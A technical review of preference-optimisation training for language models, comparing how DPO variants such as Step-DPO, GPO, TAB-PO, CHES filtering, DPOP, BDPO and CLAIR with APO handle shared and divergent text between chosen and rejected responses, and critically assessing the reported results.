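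*Marco-o1 v2* picks rejected paths that share as short a prefix as possible with the chosen path, on the grounds that too many overlapping tokens can degrade DPO. *Step-DPO* instead keeps every correct step up to the error in the shared prefix. An earlier split leaves more text that doesn't cancel in the DPO loss, including correct steps worded differently in the two responses, so by *Step-DPO*'s reasoning it should make training worse. *Marco-o1 v2* doesn't compare early and late splits.

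*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of reworded steps because it changes the pairs but not the DPO loss. The model writes a solution, then tries four continuations from each step to estimate how likely it is to succeed from there. GPO picks the step that raises this estimate most and samples new continuations from that point, one that succeeds and one that fails. Both responses therefore begin with identical text, whereas two separately written solutions would begin differently.

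Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on GPO's pairs produced better results than ordinary DPO on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 3.8 points over three seeds. The MATH score rose from 82.4% to 86.8%. The largest gains were 6.7 points on each of two AIME sets, which is two problems out of 30. The loss still includes everything after the split, so these gains don't depend on discarding later steps.

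The gains may not come from copying the opening either. Results were worse when Yu and colleagues restarted from random steps instead of selected ones. With PPO, a reinforcement learning method, random restarts reached 79.9% on MATH, about the same as PPO without restarts (79.6%), while restarts from the selected steps reached 87.9%. PPO doesn't train on pairs, so these results offer little direct evidence about cancellation, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which decisions the model practises.

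Another option is to keep the reworded steps but reduce their influence. *TPO* (2024) adjusts each step's reward according to its correlation with the paired step, so that more distinctive steps count for more. This applies AAO's similarity weighting to steps and has the same weakness, because a correct step and an incorrect one can be very similar, as with "12 − 2 = 10" and "12 − 2 = 11".

### Divergence points in tool use

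Preference data for single steps has since spread from mathematics to agents, which are models that use software tools over many turns. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one such method, CausalFlow, which changes individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) applies the idea to customer service. The agent, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempts 375 tasks in tau2-bench, a benchmark with a simulated customer and tools for airline, retail, telecom and banking work. When the agent has both succeeded and failed at a task, the method looks for the turn where its actions in the two attempts differed.

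1. It first summarises the failed attempt's situation: the customer or booking concerned, the known facts, the last tool used and the pending goal. It searches the successful attempts for a turn with the same customer or booking, the same kind of goal, and at least 40% overlap in known facts.
2. If no turn matches, it aligns the two conversations message by message, comparing the speaker and the first 50 characters, and takes the agent's next action after the shared opening.
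3. The successful attempt's action becomes the chosen response and the failed attempt's action becomes the rejected one.

When a successful and a failed attempt diverge, both actions may be correct, as when an agent can look up two facts in either order. A successful attempt can also recover from an early mistake. Tang therefore uses the benchmark's own annotations to discard a pair if the successful attempt had made an error before the split, or if the supposedly bad action was correct. This removed 57% of candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking, so raw divergence points can be quite unreliable. After all the filters, 161 pairs remained.

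Two details could still let in bad pairs or exclude good ones. Matching by situation places the failed attempt's action in the successful attempt's conversation, where it may look worse than it was, and the printed algorithm runs the correctness check only on pairs from the message-by-message method. The message-by-message method also discards pairs whose actions are more than 80% similar as text. This could exclude two tool calls that differ only in a booking number, the agent's equivalent of "12" against "14".

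The average reward was 0.304 for the original agent, 0.338 with a planning guide called ToolGraph, and 0.355 with ToolGraph and DPO. Compared with ToolGraph alone, adding DPO improved results on 40 airline and retail tasks and worsened them on 25. The training pairs came from the same tasks as the test. There was also no comparison with DPO on whole conversations, so the results don't show how much starting at the point of divergence helped.

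The gain also depended on the training settings. Tang tried 16 configurations of β, learning rate and number of steps, and reports three in detail.

| Configuration | β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen log-ratio | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | Best average reward |
| 5 | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | Banking fell to 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | Severe losses in airline and retail |

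Configurations 4 and 5 differ only by 50 training steps. The banking score had little room to fall, since ToolGraph alone scored 0.058 there. Still, the margin is largest in the worst run, where the chosen actions had become less likely than under the reference model. By Tang's definition, a log-ratio of −1.16 corresponds to about 31% of the original probability. The method trains on nothing before the divergence, so removing the shared opening doesn't prevent this likelihood displacement. Tang found the sign of the chosen log-ratio more useful than the margin or the accuracy for choosing a checkpoint.

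Some failures have no useful divergence point. In about half of the telecom attempts, the model used all 50 turns looking things up without taking any action, and DPO hardly changed that.

### Shared tokens that stay untrained

TAB-PO responds to the opposite complaint, that cancellation leaves shared tokens untrained even where the model is unsure of them. Fodeh and colleagues train models to output lists of records, each with a label, a quotation from the source and sometimes links to other records. To make a rejected output, they take the correct list and change one label or link, or add or remove a record. Most of these edits copy confusions the SFT model showed on validation data. If the edit is in the ninth record of ten, DPO gets no direct signal from the first eight.

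TAB-PO keeps the DPO loss and adds a second term:

loss = DPO loss + λ × average of −log p over uncertain chosen tokens

Here p is the model's current probability for a token, and a token counts as uncertain if p is below a threshold τ, which the reference configuration sets to 0.87. If a correct label has a probability of 0.6, training pushes that probability up until it passes 0.87, whether the label comes before or after the edit.

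The tests used PV-Miner, a task of labeling messages between patients and clinicians, and SciERC, a task of extracting entities and their relations from scientific text. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, for PV-Miner's detailed labels and SciERC's relations.

| Model and task | SFT | DPO | DPOP | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, labels | 66.91 | 65.36 | 66.66 | 74.01 |
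| Llama 3.1 8B, labels | 74.46 | 75.81 | 75.59 | 80.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, labels | 80.13 | 79.77 | 80.55 | 82.71 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, relations | 22.51 | 25.16 | 26.95 | 38.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, relations | 50.55 | 51.06 | 51.04 | 56.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, relations | 53.31 | 54.51 | 52.83 | 58.68 |

The gains are large and consistent, and DPOP's weak results suggest that a term protecting the chosen response's overall probability isn't enough. But the added term is SFT on selected tokens, and the selection may matter less than the SFT. Raising the threshold to 0.95, which admits more tokens, lowered the PV-Miner label score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only from 78.08 to 77.90. Making the term four times as strong raised the score to 80.81. The ablations don't include SFT for the same number of extra steps, or an SFT term on every token, so they can't show how much the threshold or the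 preference pairs contribute.

They also do not separate uncertain tokens before the edit from those after it. The label score rose from 78.08 to 82.60 when each example had three rejected outputs instead of one. This fits the complaint about untrained openings, because each new edit exposes another part of the record list to the preference loss, but the added training pairs could also explain the gain.

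A threshold of 0.25 lowered the score to 48.58, far below plain DPO's 70.68, which is surprising because this setting leaves most tokens to DPO alone. One possible reason is that the added term is averaged over the qualifying tokens, so when only one or two very unlikely tokens qualify, they receive its whole weight.

### Training on the start of each response

The approaches so far assume that someone can find the important difference between the two responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a cruder rule and cut off the end of both responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on Skywork, a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, and measured its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score.

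| Share of each response kept | No DPO | 100% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 21.45 | 24.90 | 25.19 | 24.85 | 23.51 | 21.13 |

Training on the first 40% of each response worked about as well as training on the whole response, while training on only the first quarter gave no gain. In a separate comparison of a DPO model with its SFT starting point, the two models' predictions differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on. *Shallow Preference Signals* also reports the same early concentration in responses written by people, so it isn't just a product of how language models write.

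This suggests that in general chat data, much of the usable preference signal is in the opening of a response. Two separately written answers usually diverge within a few words, and the opening often determines the approach, the tone or the answer itself. Later tokens mostly follow from that choice, so cutting them removes little of the signal. They do still carry some, however. When Qi and colleagues used a DPO model's log-ratios to predict the preferred response, accuracy kept rising as they included more of the text.

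Truncating responses at a fixed position can't replace finding where they diverge. The first half of each response in the original apples pair is the same six tokens, so keeping only that half would leave nothing to learn from. In a long proof with a late error, a 50% cut would discard the step that Step-DPO trains on. Qi and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

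## The case that similar internal representations do the harm

Edit distance compares the text of two responses, but training acts on the hidden states the model computes from that text. Two responses can have similar hidden states without sharing a word. Razin and colleagues argue that this internal similarity makes chosen responses lose probability under DPO. If so, filtering pairs by shared text would often remove the wrong ones.

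### Responses of a single token

In the single-token experiments, the chosen and rejected responses share no text. Each prompt comes from the Persona dataset and contains a statement and a question about whether the model would say such a thing. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of these prompts with one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They did this with ten different prompts for each pair of words and excluded any run in which the loss rose.

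When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the rise of "Yes" was temporary. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which the tokeniser treats as a separate token. That token had gained 0.90. By step 100, most of the probability was on that token and on "No" with a space in front. A developer who stopped after five steps would therefore have a model that often answers yes, while the fully trained model answers no again, using different tokens.

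The drops that Razin and colleagues report are the largest falls between any two steps, which can differ a lot from the change over the whole run. In four of their six main combinations of model and word pair, the chosen word was on average more probable after 100 steps than before the first. With Gemma-2B, for instance, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 at some point but ended 0.84 above where it started. The group defines likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so those four cases don't meet that definition.

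The temporary reversal doesn't depend on SFT or on DPO's exact loss. In seven of ten runs that trained Gemma-2B without SFT to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" gained about 0.40 within five steps. With IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, OLMo-1B's "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25.

The theory behind these results concerns the tokens' output vectors. In one small step, the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to

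m − (1 − P₊ + P₋) × (w₊ · w₋) − sum over other tokens z of P(z) × w_z · (w₊ − w₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, w₊ and w₋ are their output vectors, and m is never negative. The chosen token's probability is more likely to fall if the two output vectors point the same way, or if other probable tokens have output vectors that point in the direction of w₊ − w₋.

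Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose one direction in the model's internal space encodes agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training moves the hidden state towards "Yes". DPO also adjusts the output vectors of "No" and "Never", which favours "No", and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

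### From hidden states to CHES

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues treat every hidden state as a vector that training can change freely. This is a simplification, because the hidden states of a real model all come from the same weights. The change in the chosen response's log-probability then includes two sums over hidden states:

sum of α × (h · h′) over pairs of chosen positions − sum of α × (h · h′) over pairs of one chosen and one rejected position

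Here h and h′ are the hidden states at two positions, and α is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at those positions, which lies between −2 and 2. Each error vector has one entry per token in the vocabulary, calculated by subtracting the token's predicted probability from 1 if that token actually follows and from 0 otherwise. The earlier output-layer calculation for "apples", 0.02 − 0.08 × 0.9, is a small case of this formula, where 0.02 and 0.08 are values of α and 0.9 is the similarity between the two hidden states.

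On average, over 69% of the α values were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. They therefore set every α to 1, which leaves the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ is the sum of the hidden states in the chosen response, and H₋ is the sum in the rejected one. A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, in which the chosen response's probability falls if c·r exceeds ‖c‖². CHES takes much less compute because it needs one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

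Suppose the chosen response has two tokens, with hidden states (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum is (3, 1), and its squared length is 10. The last column of the table uses a length-normalised version of CHES, which replaces both sums with averages.

| Hidden states of the rejected response | Sum | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (1, 1), the same as the chosen response | (3, 1) | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
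| (1, 0), (1, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 − 10 = −2 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0), (1, 2), (1, 0), (1, 2) | (4, 4) | 16 − 10 = 6 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1), (−1, 2) | (−1, 3) | 0 − 10 = −10 | −2.5 |

Doubling the length of the rejected response raises CHES from −2 to 6, although the added hidden states only repeat the old ones. Longer rejected responses also tend to raise CHES in real models. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of paired UltraFeedback responses are positive, so extra rejected tokens nearly always add to the score. The third response scores higher than an exact copy of the chosen one, so a high CHES can't mean only that two responses are alike.

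Setting α to 1 also discards information that matters for near-identical pairs. In the earlier calculation, whether "apples" lost or gained probability depended on the model's predictions. The hidden states were equally similar in both cases, so CHES does not distinguish them. At the tenth token, where the responses diverge, α between "12" and "14" is about −0.37, so identical hidden states there help the chosen response, but CHES counts them as harmful. Ten of the apples pair's twelve hidden states are the same in both responses, so its CHES is probably small compared with its two terms and a poor guide to what training will do to the chosen answer.

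CHES also scores each pair separately. For single-token responses, however, Razin and colleagues prove that training on other prompts can lower the probability of a chosen response too, even if that response is not the rejected one in any other pair.

### CHES against edit distance

Razin and colleagues tested whether CHES identifies the pairs that cause displacement better than textual similarity does. They scored pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, another dataset of general instructions, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model, they took the 512 pairs with the lowest scores, the 512 with the highest, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset and measured the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

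On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score matched their order by displacement exactly for every model. The chosen responses became much less probable in the highest-scoring subset and more probable in the lowest. Length-adjusted edit distance did not predict displacement. When it was used to rank the subsets, the chosen responses became more probable at nearly every percentile, and the few declines were small. Ranking pairs by the similarity of their final hidden states worked no better. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

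This result is the strongest evidence against using edit distance as a general warning sign, but it doesn't show that near-identical pairs are safe. UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, so even the pairs with the smallest edit distances in a sample of 5,000 may differ in much of their wording. Shared endings caused displacement in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiment. Razin and colleagues accept that small edit distances can cause displacement in controlled settings, and claim only that edit distance doesn't predict it in more general ones.

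Length may explain part of CHES's success. The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and usually shorter in low-scoring pairs. One of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs had a chosen response of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. A longer response tends to have a longer gradient, so the entanglement condition alone implies that a long rejected response can lower the probability of the chosen one. The comparison did not include a ranking by difference in length. It also used the original CHES, even though Razin and colleagues switched to the length-normalised version when they filtered data. It is therefore unclear how much hidden-state similarity predicts beyond length.

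### Training a model to refuse

In the group's best-known result, displacement did practical harm. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and used about 370 of them for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were chosen over non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model selected the chosen one. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, since the two models already refused most such requests.

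The training was meant only to teach refusal, but DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The reward model's choices don't seem to be the cause, because picking the preferred response at random within each type gave similar results.

Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of same-type pair alone lowered refusal rates much as training on the full dataset did. This fits the theory, but it doesn't separate the effect of internal similarity from that of shared wording, because two refusals from the same model probably have similar hidden states and share many phrases.

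Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES, about 18 pairs, prevented the fall in refusal rate. Adding an SFT term for the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

Filtering also reduced the amount of training. Razin and colleagues trained for one pass over the data in batches of 32, so the 18 remaining pairs gave one update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. They didn't include a run on a random 5% of the pairs, which would have shown how much of the protection came from training less. Less training can't explain all of it, because the refusal rate rose above its starting level.

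They also trained on pairs of responses from various models, in which humans had labelled one response a refusal and the other a non-refusal. The chosen responses became more probable and refusal rates did not fall. This supports the advice to use clearly different responses, though the learning rate in this run was a fifth of that in the others.

Razin and colleagues don't recommend filtering every preference dataset this way. DPO often improves general instruction following, so they think displacement is often benign there and needs no remedy. They leave open whether CHES filtering would help in such settings. Most chat prompts have many acceptable answers, and a good paraphrase may well gain the probability that the chosen wording loses.

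### Where the lost probability goes

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland proposed another explanation for displacement, which Razin and colleagues summarise and dispute. Their account starts with a training step that only pushes a rejected token down. This step raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most probable token gains most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

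Suppose the model is about to write the number in the apples answer and favours "13", which is wrong. The table shows one step of size 1 on the logits.

| Token | Before | After pushing "14" down | After pushing "14" down and "12" up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "13" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| "12" (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| "twelve" | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| "14" (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

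Pushing down "14" frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet "13" gains 0.10, nearly all of it from the two correct answers. But DPO also pushes "12" up in the same step, which more than reverses the loss, as the last column shows. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for single-token responses if the hidden state stays fixed, so the squeezing effect can't fully explain displacement.

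The squeezing effect may still matter after the point of divergence. There, the rejected tokens follow a context that doesn't occur in the chosen response, so no chosen token at the same position offsets the downward push. Probability in that context can then concentrate on whatever continuation the model already favoured.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs and tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. This probability declined steadily under DPO, so probability must have moved to responses outside the pair. They treat this as a fault, but a correct paraphrase of the chosen response is also outside the pair, so the measurement doesn't distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement.

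### Penalising a fall in the chosen response

Instead of removing pairs, developers can change the loss so that it protects the chosen response. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. In the form that Cho, Oh and colleagues give,

DPOP margin = margin − λ × max(0, −β × log-ratio of chosen)

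where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example with a β of 0.1, log-ratios of +2 and −3 had the same DPO loss as log-ratios of −1 and −6. DPOP leaves the first case alone. In the second, a λ of 5 subtracts 0.5 from the margin, which brings it to zero and raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.69.

While the penalty is active, it multiplies the chosen response's gradient by 1 + λ. The chosen response's probability then falls only if c·r exceeds (1 + λ)‖c‖², rather than ‖c‖² as in DPO. The penalty disappears once the chosen response regains its original probability, and the model can then keep lowering the loss just by making the rejected response less likely.

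Cho, Oh and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. In a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses each, DPOP kept the chosen responses from falling but barely raised one of them, and some responses outside the training pairs gained probability. They also argue that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen probability is close to zero. This limitation matters much less for long responses. If each token in a 100-token response loses a tenth of its probability, the log-ratio is already −10.5, and the penalty subtracts 5.3 from the margin when λ is 5 and β is 0.1. In their own Qwen run, DPOP raised the chosen responses, lowered the rejected ones and stayed close to the reference model.

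The other common protection is an SFT term for the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss + α × (−log π(chosen))

In this formula, α is a fixed weight unrelated to the α in the theory of hidden states. The coefficient on the chosen response's gradient becomes β × σ(−margin) + α. At the start of training, with a β of 0.1 and an α of 1, DPO contributes 0.05 and the SFT term contributes 1. DPO's contribution shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT term's stays the same. Cho, Oh and colleagues conclude that an α large enough to prevent displacement can dominate training. In their Qwen run, it pushed the chosen responses towards a probability of 100% and moved the model far from the reference model.

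A hundred passes over a small dataset encourage memorisation, however, and the balance between the two terms depends on whether the code sums or averages the token losses in the SFT term. The figure of 1 assumes a sum. If the code averages over a 200-token response, the SFT coefficient is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial share. An α that works in one codebase may therefore be far too strong or too weak in another.

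### Limiting the influence of the rejected response

Cho, Oh and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained model's and the reference model's. If ρ is the rejected response's probability divided by its reference probability, then

BDPO margin = β × (log-ratio of chosen − log[λρ + 1 − λ])

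where λ now sets the mixture. At a λ of 0.5, driving ρ all the way to zero adds only log 2, about 0.69, to the difference inside the brackets. With a β of 0.1, a margin of 0.5 needs a difference of 5, so at least 4.31 must come from the chosen response. That is a 74-fold increase in its probability, or about 4% for each token in a 100-token response.

BDPO also guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability (half when λ is 0.5), provided the pair's loss never rises above its starting value. Ordinary training uses many pairs at once and can raise the loss on some of them, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

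With BDPO at a λ of 0.5, the rejected gradient also starts with half the weight of the chosen one, so the two no longer cancel on a shared opening and training raises its probability. Even a pair of identical responses acts as a weak SFT example. In this respect, BDPO resembles Dutulescu and colleagues' control run with uniform weights on rejected tokens.

Cho, Oh and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, then tested the losses on IFEval, a set of 541 instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied. For GSM8K, they trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems.

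| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO has the best score in every column, but each figure comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 instructions, so sampling error alone is nearly 2 points, as large as most of the gaps on that benchmark. DPO improved on the small SFT model's IFEval score of 23.03. If displacement occurred in that run too, it did not prevent that improvement, which fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning.

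### Balancing the two gradients

The protections so far fix in advance how strongly the loss favours the chosen response. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out how strong that preference needs to be. Many preference losses produce a step of the form a × c − b × r, where c and r are again the chosen and rejected gradients, and the loss determines the weights a and b. If the cosine between the gradients is positive, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

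cosine × ‖r‖/‖c‖ ≤ a/b ≤ (1/cosine) × ‖r‖/‖c‖

Both responses lose probability when a/b is below this range and gain it when a/b is above. In DPO, a/b is always 1. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one and the cosine between them is 0.8, the range is 1.6 to 2.5, so DPO lowers the probability of both responses.

Some losses treat the two responses separately, which lets a/b change during training. One of them, DIL-BCE, weights the chosen response by σ(−log-ratio) and the rejected one by σ(log-ratio). If the chosen response's log-ratio is −1 and the rejected one's is −6, the weights are 0.73 and 0.002, so nearly all of the update goes toward restoring the chosen response's probability. In Chen and colleagues' runs, DIL-BCE mostly stayed within the range, while DDRO, which also treats the responses separately, sometimes left it.

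Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients so that a/b equals ‖r‖/‖c‖, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. This amounts to dividing each gradient by its own length, which Yuan and colleagues proposed but did not test. To save computation, the method measures the lengths only in the output layer or the last trainable adapter. It added less than half an hour to an 11-hour Mistral run.

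The method has the least room for error on near-identical pairs. At a cosine of 0.99, the range in the example above shrinks to between 1.98 and 2.02. Reward calibration uses running averages of the ratios because single steps are too noisy, so it will often miss a range that narrow for an individual pair.

The table gives average scores over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, without and with reward calibration.

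| Loss | Mistral-7B, without | Mistral-7B, with | Qwen2.5-7B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral is measured against an uncalibrated run with odd scores. That run scored 22.70 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets about 25, but 37.60 on GSM8K, in line with the models that had not collapsed. Its ARC score and two others also match those of the collapsed DDRO run to the last digit. Displacement is unlikely to produce this pattern, and a fault in the training or evaluation seems at least as likely an explanation.

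On Qwen, calibration added 0.48 points to DPO's average and 1.33 to DIL-BCE's. DIL-BCE treats the two responses separately, yet without calibration it had the lowest Qwen average in the table. Better-behaved probabilities therefore don't reliably bring better scores. The results omit the starting models' scores, so we can't tell whether DPO had lowered them.

Chen and colleagues say that their analysis explains the squeezing effect, because the term −b × (c·r) lowers the probability of the chosen response. The analysis does explain how that probability can fall, but not which other responses become more likely, because its equations include only the two responses in the pair.

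## The case that overlap helps

A preference label records which of two responses was preferred, but not why. In the original apples pair the reason is clear, because the responses differ only in one number. If the rejected answer had also opened with a greeting and run to three paragraphs, the label would still be correct, but the model could lower the loss by learning to skip greetings or write less, without learning anything about multiplication.

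Irrelevant differences do little lasting harm if they are random, since a greeting that counts against one response will count in favour of another. They cause trouble when they consistently correlate with the label. Huang and Goyal saw this in a pilot study when they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on pairs in which Gemma 2 9B had written every chosen response and Mistral 7B every rejected one. The model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.43 to 8.99, and its answers filled up with emojis and formatting. Of the ten tokens that became most common, they counted five as emoji tokens, and most of the rest were marks for bold text and bullet points. One of those five is actually Llama 2's code for a line break, which is also formatting. Much the same tokens were more common in the chosen training responses than in the rejected ones.

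A second pilot used human solutions to GSM8K problems as the chosen responses and the model's own solutions as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The model had learned to write more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations.

### Revising the model's own answer

If a model learns the wrong thing from dissimilar pairs, one remedy is to create the chosen response by revising the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model to be trained, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a teacher correcting a student, then makes minimal changes so that the answer is clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copies everything that needs no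 correction. The revised answer becomes the chosen response.

They built three other datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts for comparison.

- On-policy judge: Llama writes two answers and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better one.
- Off-policy judge: other models wrote both answers, and the labels come from UltraFeedback.
- Stronger preferred: GPT-4 Turbo writes a fresh answer, which automatically beats Llama's.

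The last one matters most for the argument. It uses the same strong model as CLAIR for the chosen responses and the same weaker model for the rejected ones, but the two models write their responses independently.

CLAIR's pairs are the most alike, with an average Jaccard similarity of 43.11% and an edit distance of 1,108 characters. But they are far less alike than the apples pair, whose Jaccard similarity is 92%, and not much more alike than two ordinary answers from the same model, which have a similarity of 39.06% and a distance of 1,258. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' printed example, the revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, but it also rewrites most of the last paragraph and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

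### Losses that suit the pair

A label also doesn't show whether the chosen response is good. Suppose the chosen response scores 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6. A model whose answers usually score 9 will get worse if training makes the chosen response more likely. This is a practical concern because models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning responses in the off-policy set. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore argue that the loss should depend on whether the chosen responses are better or worse than what the model already writes.

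Their alternative is Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). Write r for β times a response's log-ratio. The two main versions are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r of chosen) + σ(r of rejected)

APO-down loss = σ(r of chosen) − σ(r of chosen − r of rejected)

APO-zero is meant for chosen responses that are better than the model's own, and it raises the probability of the chosen response while lowering that of the rejected one. APO-down is meant for chosen responses that are worse, and it lowers the probability of both, but lowers the rejected one's more.

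The gradients show how this affects shared text. Let d(r) = σ(r) × (1 − σ(r)), which peaks at 0.25 when r is 0 and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. Leaving out the common factor β, the weights on the two responses' gradients are

| Loss | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−margin) | −σ(−margin) |
| APO-zero | d(r of chosen) | −d(r of rejected) |
| APO-down | d(margin) − d(r of chosen) | −d(margin) |

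At the start of training, APO-zero weights the chosen and rejected gradients equally, as DPO does. The gradients from a shared opening therefore cancel, and gradient entanglement can still make the chosen response less likely. If the rejected response's r later drops to −3 while the chosen response's stays at 0, DPO gives each gradient a weight of about 0.05. APO-zero gives the rejected gradient about the same weight but leaves the chosen gradient at 0.25, so it keeps raising the probability of the chosen response, including any text the two responses share.

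APO-down starts with a weight of 0 on the chosen response and −0.25 on the rejected one, so the two don't cancel on a shared opening, and training lowers its probability. That should suit CLAIR poorly, because the shared text is the part of the model's answer that GPT-4 Turbo kept.

### CLAIR's results

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained for 18 epochs and tested the checkpoint from each epoch on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions drawn from other benchmarks, with known answers. The starting model scored 41.45. Each result below gives the change at the best checkpoint, then the average change over all 18.

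| Dataset | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11% | 1,108 | +0.55 / −1.68 | +7.65 / +2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
| On-policy judge | 39.06% | 1,258 | +4.00 / +0.56 | +4.65 / +0.02 | +3.65 / +1.60 |
| Off-policy judge | 18.05% | 1,203 | +1.10 / −0.74 | +0.80 / −1.99 | +2.70 / +0.64 |
| Stronger preferred | 24.35% | 1,607 | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

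The 7.65-point gain closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but it required APO-zero. With plain DPO, the revised pairs produced almost no gain and did worse than pairs of ordinary answers. On a later version of the benchmark, DPO did about equally well with both kinds of pairs (+5.05 and +5.20), and CLAIR's lead with APO-zero shrank to 0.6 points. Reporting the best checkpoint also inflates the results, since it was chosen from 18 by its score on the same benchmark.

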